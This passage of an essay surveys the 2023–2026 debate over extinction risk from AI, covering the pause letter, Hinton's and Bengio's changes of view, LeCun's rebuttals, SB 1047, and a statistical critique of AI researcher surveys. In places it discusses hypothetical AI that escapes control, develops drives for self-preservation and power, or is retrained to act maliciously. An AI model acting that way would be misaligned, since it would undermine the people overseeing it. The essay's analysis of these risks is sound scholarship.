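The experts' results are the most interesting but also the least reliable. People rated their own familiarity with the arguments, and only after the talk, so those at "expert level" may not work on AI. There were also only ten of them. Even if experts were as likely to raise their estimates as the people who had heard a great deal, there would be about an 8 percent chance that none of the ten did. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have better appreciated one of Kestin's counterarguments, that language models learn from human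 writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. However, only two people lowered their estimates, and the survey had no question about why.

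## Warnings and rebuttals reach the public, 2023 and 2024

Most of Soares's listeners at Harvard already knew the case for worrying about AI, but three years earlier few people outside the field had heard it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. By summer 2023, some of the best-known scientists in AI were arguing in newspapers, and on a stage in Toronto, about whether their own work might lead to human extinction.

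### The pause letter

The first big public warning was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that covered every key developer, and a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter has 31,810 signatures. Bengio added his on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

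"Pause Giant AI Experiments" did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and the computing power behind it secret, so another laboratory could not have known for certain whether the pause covered its next system. The letter also named no one to verify the pause and set no condition for ending it.

The letter was also vague about the danger. It posed four questions, about propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation, and someone who feared only one of these could honestly sign. A signature therefore showed that a person thought the laboratories were moving too fast, but revealed very little about their p(doom). It also didn't show that they would stay out of the race. Elon Musk signed and then announced his own AI company, xAI, in July, and none of the leading laboratories paused.

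### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, did not sign. He later explained that he had not wanted to criticise Google or its competitors while he worked at Google. When CBS News asked him that March how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he answered, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*). In early May he announced his resignation and began to speak at length. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people, and he now thought it was very close.

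Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, according to MIT Sloan. He gave two main reasons for changing his mind.

Hinton's first reason was his suspicion that GPT-4's learning method might be better than the brain's. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and the largest language models of the time had perhaps a hundredth as many, yet GPT-4 knew far more than any one person. Time calculated that, at the rate companies were enlarging their models, AI could match the brain's number of connections in less than five years. Hinton's comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because a language model also reads thousands of times more text than a person could, and might therefore know more even if its learning method were worse.

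The second reason, about copying, is stronger. Unlike people, digital machines can share what they learn almost perfectly. Suppose a network has 100 billion connections and stores each one as a 16-bit number. A cable that carries a billion bits a second can copy all of those numbers to another machine in about 27 minutes. Speech carries about 39 bits a second, so a person would need around 1,300 years to read them aloud. A thousand copies of one AI could each study something different and then pool what they learned.

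Both reasons concern how capable AI will become, not whether a more capable AI would harm anyone, which was the point LeCun disputed.

### What changed Bengio's mind

Bengio's revision is easier to follow because he described it step by step in August 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He says that for most of a career that began in 1986, he hardly thought about harmful uses of his research because the results were so far from human ability. He expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries. In 2019 he read a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and understood the argument that a machine with the wrong goals could be dangerous, but he still believed that AI research was on a good course and that such dangers were far off.

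When ChatGPT came out he first looked for its failures, and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. The system had mastered language, which he had not expected, and in most cases it at least appeared to reason. GPT-4 was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, though he thought its makers had probably changed nothing fundamental and had mostly added computing power and data. Bengio had argued in his own papers that such reasoning needed missing ingredients, and had spent more than two years working on a way to supply them. If scale alone went part of the way, and his own method might go further, then his old estimate had to be wrong. He replaced it with 5 to 20 years, at 90 percent confidence. (That range starts in 2028, so nobody can score it yet.)

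The shorter timescale led him to other worries. He noticed that people could easily turn a harmless model into a malicious one by giving it new instructions or a little extra training. People had already used a program called AutoGPT to turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on the internet. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make such an agent controllable.

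He had already defended a version of the argument about misaligned goals against LeCun in the 2019 Facebook exchange, four years before he changed the direction of his work. ChatGPT changed his estimate of when a superhuman machine might exist, but gave him no new evidence that such a machine would have bad goals. He now thought his own research might bring about a danger he had previously accepted in principle.

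Bengio writes that the emotional part was harder. The BBC had reported that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told anyone that. He had said that the change was difficult for someone who had built a career and an identity around doing something useful. He argues that people want to think of themselves as good, so they dismiss the idea that they may be contributing to a disaster, or look for comforting arguments. He thinks he did this himself after reading Russell. He also writes that he could not stop thinking about his grandson, who was then 20 months old. In an interview with Time that August, he compared the experience to apparently acting well all your life and then being told that you had been building a bomb.

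He applies the same suspicion to both camps, including his own. Several machine-learning models can fit the same data equally well and still make very different predictions about cases unlike anything in the data, and he suggests that experts who commit to one view of the future behave in much the same way. He thinks it would be better to give some weight to every view that fits the facts, which rules out both certainty about doom and ridicule of people who fear it. He also distinguishes caution in science from caution in action, using an example from 1939. Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction was about 10 percent likely and considered it conservative to play the possibility down, while Leo Szilard considered it conservative to assume that it would happen and prepare.

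Bengio's account is good evidence that he is sincere, because few people would invent a reason to regret their life's work, but it is weaker evidence that he is right. The psychology he describes explains why a researcher might resist a true warning, but a researcher resisting a false one would look the same from the outside. His own incentives have since reversed. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build trustworthy AI, and in September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany awarded it CAN$300 million, according to The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*. If he now decided that the danger was small, admitting it would be painful too. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio wrote that he would really like somebody to convince him not to worry. He was still worried in a CBS News interview published on 24 November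 2026, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

### The same evidence, and no change

LeCun had seen the same chatbots, but in June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He explained his reasons at length that month to The Hub, a Canadian news site.

The chatbots had not surprised him much. He said that the important advances in language had come two or three years earlier, and that the public noticed only when a company released a product. If that is true, he had little reason to update, because evidence moves people only as far as it differs from what they expected. Suppose two researchers each put a 5 percent chance on human-level AI arriving within 20 years. The first thinks a chatbot as good as GPT-4 would be 50 percent likely in a world where human-level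 AI is that near, and 5 percent likely in a world where it isn't. Seeing the chatbot raises that researcher's estimate to about 34 percent. The second thinks the chatbot was 90 percent likely in either world, and stays at 5. (These numbers are invented, and LeCun described his lack of surprise only afterwards, when it is easy to feel that one saw something coming.)

LeCun said that Hinton had gone through "some sort of epiphany", cutting his estimate of the time to human-level AI from 50 or 100 years to perhaps 20, and had only then begun to think about the consequences. LeCun said that others had thought about them for a long time and reached a different view. He still held, as he had in 2019, that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. He said that orangutans lack this drive, while baboons and chimpanzees have it because they evolved in hierarchies. He also expected defenders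 to have stronger AI than criminals, and noted that social networks already used AI to find terrorist propaganda.

His main comparison was between asking for safe human-level AI in 2023 and asking for safe turbojets in 1930, since neither had been invented at the time. He expected engineers to begin with systems much less intelligent than people, run them where they could be switched off, and improve them gradually. If a design proved too dangerous, they would abandon it, as the United States had abandoned nuclear-powered cars and rockets. This last step is the weakest in his argument, since it assumes that the danger will become apparent while stopping is still possible, and that competing companies will then stop.

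LeCun also conceded that language models like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe", and said that anyone who believed scale alone would bring them to human-level intelligence should expect the result to be unsafe too. So he and Bengio nearly agreed that if scaling these models produced human-level AI, it would be unsafe. Bengio thought existing methods might go most of the way to human-level AI, while LeCun thought they lacked essential parts. LeCun bet that better designs, able to reason and plan, would replace such models within five years. He had his own design in mind, but admitted that nobody had built it and "we don't know if it works". The five years end in June 2028, and language models still power the leading systems.

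### One sentence about extinction

At the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, although the pause letter had accused their companies of being in an "out-of-control race".

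They could sign because the sentence contained no instruction to stop. It also left out how likely extinction was, when it might happen and how AI would cause it. Someone who put the risk at 1 percent could agree with it, and so could Hendrycks, the center's director, who put it at over 80 percent. Signatories could also interpret the comparison to nuclear war and pandemics differently, because governments limit nuclear weapons with treaties and inspections but prepare for pandemics largely by funding more research, some of it on dangerous viruses.

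The statement showed that concern about extinction was common among people at the top of the field, which outsiders had often doubted. It could not show how common, because it collected signatures only from people who agreed.

### The Munk Debate

At a public debate in Toronto on 22 June, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, who had helped lead the campaign for a pause, argued that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Like the statement, the motion included no date or probability, and the two speakers on each side had different reasons for their position.

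| Speaker | Side | Is AI beyond human level coming? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | For | Yes | AI could pursue goals that conflict with ours, obey a murderer, or simply outcompete people at every job and decision |
| Bengio | For | Yes, perhaps within 5 to 20 years | The risk is too large to rule out, especially from misuse |
| LeCun | Against | Yes, but essential parts are missing | People will build it to be safe |
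| Mitchell | Against | Not in the foreseeable future | The fear is speculation that takes attention from real harms |

LeCun and Mitchell could not both be right about the future, but a vote against the motion counted for both.

Before the debate 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports that the opponents won with a swing of 3 percent, which implies 64 to 36 afterwards. Another published tally put the second vote at 61 to 39. The voting system failed in the hall, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and nobody has said how many people replied.

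A shift of a few points under those conditions shows almost nothing about the arguments. If 500 randomly chosen people had answered each time, chance would typically have moved the result by about 3 points, and people who answer an email after a debate are not a random sample. In a separate notice, Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net swing doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. If 20 percent of the audience had left Bengio's side and 17 percent had joined it, the swing would also have been 3 points. The safest reading is that a clear majority thought AI posed an existential threat before the debate, and that hearing leading experts argue about it did not change this.

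### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Mitchell's complaint about attention already had a history. The pause letter's first source for its claim of "profound risks" is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the costs and biases of large language models. Timnit Gebru left Google over the paper. The title refers to the idea that these models string words together from statistical patterns without understanding them.

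Gebru and three of her co-authors, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell), replied within days. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as marking AI-generated material so people can recognise it. But they objected to its picture of "powerful digital minds", which they thought exaggerated what the technology could do, excused the companies building it, and drew attention away from harm those companies were already causing. They named the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for their products.

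Vice President Kamala Harris made a similar point at Britain's AI safety summit that November. When an abusive partner threatens a woman with faked explicit photographs, Harris asked, is that not "existential for her"? Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, interprets her question as "safety for whom?".

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one part of the charge, that warnings about extinction make people worry less about present harms such as bias or misinformation. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or praised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate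 harms. Participants were generally much more concerned about the immediate harms.

That is strong evidence against the claim that the two worries compete within one person's mind, at least shortly after reading a headline. But some critics mean competition for time, money and scrutiny, which headline experiments cannot measure. A legislature has limited time, a foundation can spend each dollar only once, and a company that has to answer questions about hypothetical superintelligence may face fewer about its present conduct.

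Vertesi, boyd and colleagues develop this criticism furthest in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (2026). They compare five topics, including safety, to the decoys a magician uses to distract the audience from the trick. They write that while critics argue about what AI is or might become, a few companies and investors gain control of chips, energy, data centres and government policy. They also say that in 2023, academics and civil-society groups suddenly had to present their work as a contribution to AI, or as criticism of it, to win grants.

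The account by Vertesi and her colleagues explains why public opinion is the wrong place to look for evidence, but it is harder to test than the simple version. It also implies that parts of AI ethics would be decoys, because they count studies of how biased AI models are among the technical details that keep attention off money and power. A direct test would compare budgets and laws over time to see whether work on present harms shrank as work on extinction grew.

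The legal record partly supports the critics. California wrote a bill almost entirely about catastrophe. But President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered civil rights and lost jobs as well as biological weapons, and Wang thinks the vagueness of the word "safety" helped groups with these different concerns cooperate on it. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, a year after the extinction statement. People can also work on both problems, as Bengio did when he helped produce the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018.

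### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to publish a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care that it did not cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

Wang compares this with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, under which a system was safe if independent auditors had checked it for harms such as discrimination. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. A cheap program that unfairly rejects women for jobs would fall far below the bill's cost threshold, while a fair chatbot that helped somebody make a biological weapon might pass an audit for discrimination.

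Experts took sides on the bill in open letters and newspaper articles during the summer of 2024. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it and called it the bare minimum. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose collection of labelled images helped start the boom in neural networks, opposed it, as did LeCun and Andrew Ng.

Some of this followed from their disagreement over extinction, but much of it didn't. Both sides accepted, for example, that once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, others can change it and use it in ways the developer never intended. Li concluded that the law should not hold developers responsible for uses they could not predict, and feared that they would otherwise stop sharing models with universities and small companies. Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can drive a kidney machine or a guided bomb, and wanted the law to regulate the uses. But Bengio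 had argued from the same fact in 2023 that if anybody can cheaply turn a harmless model into a dangerous one, the best time to prevent it is before release, while a single developer still controls the model.

The people who had signed the extinction statement divided too. Altman had supported regulation in the Senate, but OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic, headed by Dario Amodei, first asked for changes, mainly to stop the state from penalising developers before any harm had occurred. After legislators made some of them, Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Hinton wanted it passed. All three men had signed the same sentence about extinction 15 months earlier, but it gave no indication of where each would stand on the first major bill that tried to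 act on it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it targeted models by cost and size, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

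## What surveys of AI researchers have found, 2012 to 2026

Both sides in the fight over SB 1047 quoted famous scientists, but legislators could learn little from them about what most AI researchers believed. Surveys can reach far more people than an open letter, but a small change in a question's wording can shift forecasts by decades, and most invited researchers don't reply.

### One poll and two headlines

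Bostrom's *Superintelligence* drew on surveys that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the median respondent gave "high-level machine intelligence" an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075.

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected to Bostrom's reliance on these surveys and arranged one of his own. In March 2016 the AAAI, the main American society for AI research, sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it has honored for long and significant contributions to the field. The question was when "we will achieve" superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition ("much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field"). Eighty fellows replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives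 the percentages, from which the numbers of people can be calculated.

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Fifty-four people expected superintelligence in more than 25 years, which Etzioni considered "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and 20 chose "never". Together they made up 92.5 percent of the replies, and Etzioni wrote in MIT Technology Review that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that he could just as easily have written that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable, a figure that counts the same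 54 people together with the 6 who expected it sooner.

So the same 54 people make up most of both majorities, and the poll had no question about whether they were worried. Russell, who was one of them, had answered "more than 25 years" and then read that people who gave this answer saw no threat. He and Dafoe pointed out, using climate change as an example, that a danger can be decades away and still be worth preparing for. Their alternative headline also overstates the result, because choosing the likeliest of four answers doesn't mean believing that the outcome is inevitable.

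Dafoe and Russell took their evidence about danger from Bostrom's survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that the effect of human-level AI on humanity would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That question did concern harm, but "on balance bad" could describe lasting unemployment, so the answers don't show how many respondents feared extinction. Etzioni responded in November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that time would tell about the remaining differences.

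### Four rounds of nearly the same questions

Also in 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, began asking researchers for probabilities as well as dates. She repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published in certain leading venues, rather than choosing the experts itself. The venues were two conferences at first and have been five conferences and a journal since 2023.

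The 2022 round had 738 respondents, about 17 percent of the people invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15 percent. For the latest round, in December 2024, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or about 10 percent. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. The results came out only in September 2026, but researchers answered this newest large survey before AI models reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad.

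| Round | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Years away at the time | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 10% |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines high-level machine intelligence as machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. It asks respondents to ignore tasks such as jury service, where being human is an advantage, and to consider only what is feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it.

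The forecast date barely moved in the six years before summer 2022, but by October 2023 it had come 12 years closer. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between is the obvious explanation, although the survey also expanded from two venues to six in the 2023 round. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of earlier rounds, so a change of wording cannot explain much of the shift.

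The last column combines answers to two different questions. The 2016 survey asked about "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, while the figures for later rounds come from a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that nobody can tell how much of the answer refers to literal extinction, but that there is some evidence the share is low. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind.

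A small change in opinion can double the median, so the rise from 5 to 10 percent is less dramatic than it looks. AI Impacts asked three versions of the risk question in December 2024, and 51 percent of the 1,489 answers were 10 percent or higher. If about fifteen of those answers had been below 10 percent instead, the median would have dropped below 10, perhaps to 5, because people tend to answer in round numbers.

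The mean answer to the general question was 18.3 percent, well above the median, because a minority gave very high estimates. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents answered 1 percent or less and another quarter answered 25 percent or more, so the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 25.

The researchers also disagreed about the pace of AI development. When asked in the survey which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster pace than the present one, 34 percent chose a slower one, and 29 percent chose no change. They agreed much more about research, with 72 percent wanting more work on AI safety.

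### All tasks by 2042, all jobs by 2098

In December 2024, some respondents estimated when every occupation, rather than every task, would be automated. They gave an even chance of this happening by 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks.

It makes little sense to forecast a later date for jobs than for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job. AI Impacts assigns most questions to respondents at random, so the two dates are unlikely to come from different kinds of researcher. The difference must come mainly from the questions.

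Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large but thinks the definitions and phrasing contribute. One guess is that people asked about "every task" imagine a general ability, while people asked about "every occupation" think of surgeons, priests and nursery teachers, and then give a date based on the hardest case they can think of. Another guess is that people thinking about jobs find it harder to leave out laws, customers and trade unions.

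The date for jobs is also less stable. AI Impacts found that the expected time to human-level performance fell by one to five decades between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, depending on the question. The date for tasks fell by only 12 years, so the top of that range must come from the date for jobs. Researchers whose forecast moved by nearly 50 years in 14 months probably had no firm view to begin with. Quoting only one of the two dates can make the same group appear to expect full automation within a career or beyond a lifetime.

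The risk questions have a similar fault. The general version is about future AI advances causing human extinction or disempowerment. One narrower version covers only cases where this happens because people cannot control AI, and another covers only the next 100 years. Neither narrower event can be more likely than the general one, yet in 2023 one of them had a median of 10 percent while the general one had a median of 5 percent. AI Impacts reasons that people who give 5 percent for the next century must put the risk over all time at 5 percent or more. That would follow if respondents were consistent, but their answers as a whole are not.

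Ezra Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect in a 2023 experiment. They first showed respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than with the usual question, a drop that would turn 5 percent into about 1 in 20 million. This suggests that some people write "5 percent" when they mean "very unlikely".

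AI Impacts doubts that its results come from people misreporting tiny probabilities. A person who believes in a tiny risk and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1 percent, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10 or 50 percent, and those can't all be attempts to report a one-in-a-million risk. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures, but they would be expected to give lower ones if the usual answers were mistakes. These are good reasons to think the concern is real but weaker reasons to trust the numbers, and AI Impacts itself recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

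Results also differ when surveys ask researchers for their greatest worry without offering a list. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that did this, only 3 percent named the threat of out-of-control AI to human existence, while 11 percent named malicious use, 10 percent misuse, 9 percent misinformation and 7 percent jobs. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the 3 percent figure as a correction to media hype.

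A researcher can consistently give extinction a 10 percent chance and still name misinformation as the main worry, because misinformation is nearly certain and already here. The December 2024 answers fit this, with 83 percent of respondents substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information in the next thirty years, compared with 46 percent about powerful AI with badly set goals. The 3 percent shows that few researchers put extinction first, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is, just as Etzioni's question about dates didn't measure views on danger.

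### The people who did not reply

About nine in ten of the people invited to the 2024 round did not answer. To see how much this could matter, suppose 100 researchers receive a survey, 10 reply, and 4 of those 10 agree with a statement. The reported figure is 40 percent, but the share among all 100 could be anywhere from 4 percent, if none of the other 90 agree, to 94 percent, if all of them do.

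If a fraction r of the people surveyed reply and a fraction p of those agree, the true share lies between rp and rp + (1 − r). The width of that range is 1 − r, so it depends only on the response rate. Two thousand replies from 20,000 people leave the same 90-point range as ten replies from 100. The usual margin of error, about 2.5 percentage points for 1,489 answers, covers only chance variation in a random sample, and the people who answer a survey are not a random sample. Etzioni's poll had a higher response rate, with 80 replies from 193 fellows, which puts the share expecting superintelligence within 25 years between 3 and 62 percent.

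The extremes would require very odd differences in who replies, though. If 4 percent of the people surveyed agreed, they would have to be 16 times as likely to reply as those who didn't to make up 40 percent of the replies.

| How likely people who agree are to reply, compared with the others | True share, if 40% of replies agree |
|---|---|
| 16 times as likely | 4% |
| 3 times as likely | 18% |
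| 1.5 times as likely | 31% |
| Equally likely | 40% |
| Two thirds as likely | 50% |
| One third as likely | 67% |
| One 23rd as likely | 94% |

To judge which row is realistic, we need evidence about who replies and why. Critics have accused the survey series of exaggerating the danger, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and Grace has responded with several checks on the 2023 round.

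The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so few people could have accepted or declined because of the extinction questions. About 15 percent of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction questions had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5 percent.

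AI Impacts also compared the people who replied with those who did not. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied at 84 percent of the average rate and gave higher estimates of risk, so a balanced sample might have been slightly more worried. If researchers' opinions about AI affected their chance of replying about as much as gender did, the table's range would shrink from 4–94 percent to 31–50 percent. But opinions could easily have had a larger effect than gender, because the survey was about AI.

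Some sceptics refuse to take part because of their views. In 2024 the team asked people who had declined why they did so, and two of the twelve who answered wanted to avoid helping campaigns to slow AI or to draw attention to long-term risks. A tiny informal poll suggested such people might make up about 10 percent of those who don't reply, though Grace thinks this unlikely. In the example with 100 researchers, that would be 9 of the 90 who didn't reply. If all 9 disagree with the statement and everyone else resembles the people who replied, the true share who agree is 36 percent instead of 40.

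Her best evidence comes from the respondents who had hardly considered the subject. They said they had discussed the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a few times at most, so they can't have taken the survey out of alarm about it. Their median was also 5 percent, which makes it very unlikely that worried researchers produced the headline figure by replying in large numbers. Many of the answers least open to suspicion of bias therefore come from people who had barely thought about the question.

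Checks on replies cannot account for people who were never invited. The survey team finds researchers through the venues where they publish, and believes that staff at the companies building the most advanced AI are underrepresented because those companies now publish less in those venues. Interviews can fill only part of this gap. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has released videos of twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance of extinction at about one half. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports Palisade's warning that it recruited through its contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

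### Does knowing less make researchers less worried?

The AI Impacts surveys show what researchers expect but reveal little about why. To look for reasons, Field asked his 111 respondents to rate nine statements and checked which answers tended to occur together.

Responses fell into two clusters. People who saw future AI as a tool that its users can always switch off also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who believed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Many people mixed the two outlooks. Since 43 percent agreed that the risks are overstated and 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned, at least 20 percent agreed with both.

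Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from safety research. About 47 percent said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, compared with 21 percent for instrumental convergence and 8 percent for "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

People who knew these ideas were somewhat more worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that view. With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.40.

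Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His data can't show this, because the influence could run the other way. A researcher who finds the subject silly has no reason to learn its vocabulary. Profession could also explain both the unfamiliarity and the scepticism. Safety researchers know the terms because they use them at work, and most of them presumably chose that work because they were already worried. They averaged 1.57 on the five-point scale for whether the risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They were only about a tenth of the sample. But if their familiarity was one and a half standard deviations above everyone else's, the correlation would be about −0.19 even if knowing the term made no difference among the others.

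Field included a small experiment that could separate these explanations. He randomly assigned each person one of four short readings: Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article that did not mention catastrophe. People then rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this step, or about 22 per reading, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A few minutes of reading also can't show much about the effect of years of familiarity.

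The much larger AI Impacts survey is a rough check on Field's explanation, and its results don't support it. Researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, but it should have been clearly lower if unfamiliarity made researchers sceptical. This does not refute him, because thinking about a subject is different from knowing its technical terms.

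### Expert panels

Most surveys ask each person once, but the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts new questions to a standing group. Many of the questions are about events near enough that the forecasts can soon be checked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that the median panelist expects AI to matter about as much by 2040 as a "technology of the century". Panelists differ widely on particulars, such as whether AI will by 2040 solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. A quarter of the panelists put the chance at about 81 percent and another quarter at only 30 percent.

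The panel expects faster progress than the public does. According to Portfolio, the public predicted less progress than the experts on 71 percent of the questions. For example, the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10 percent. Yet the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

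One of the panel's forecasts changed meaning when it was reported. Because nobody can measure objectively whether AI progress has been "rapid", the institute described several scenarios for 2030 and asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid one was the closest match. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. A forum user called titotal objected, and the institute corrected the wording, according to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

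An average forecast of 23 percent can reflect two very different beliefs. Every expert might give rapid progress a 23 percent chance and expect the panel to be unanimous either way. Or every expert might be sure that progress will be moderate and that 23 percent of the panel will call it rapid anyway. In the second case, the experts see no chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid.

In June 2026, MIT researchers published the results of a panel of 272 experts, who answered anonymously in three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasoning. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the experts judged a catastrophe by 2030 more than 10 percent likely. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation.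 A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, so these results are not comparable with any estimate of extinction.

### The Cybernews poll

From 1 to 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Press accounts gave different headline results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that almost 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it.

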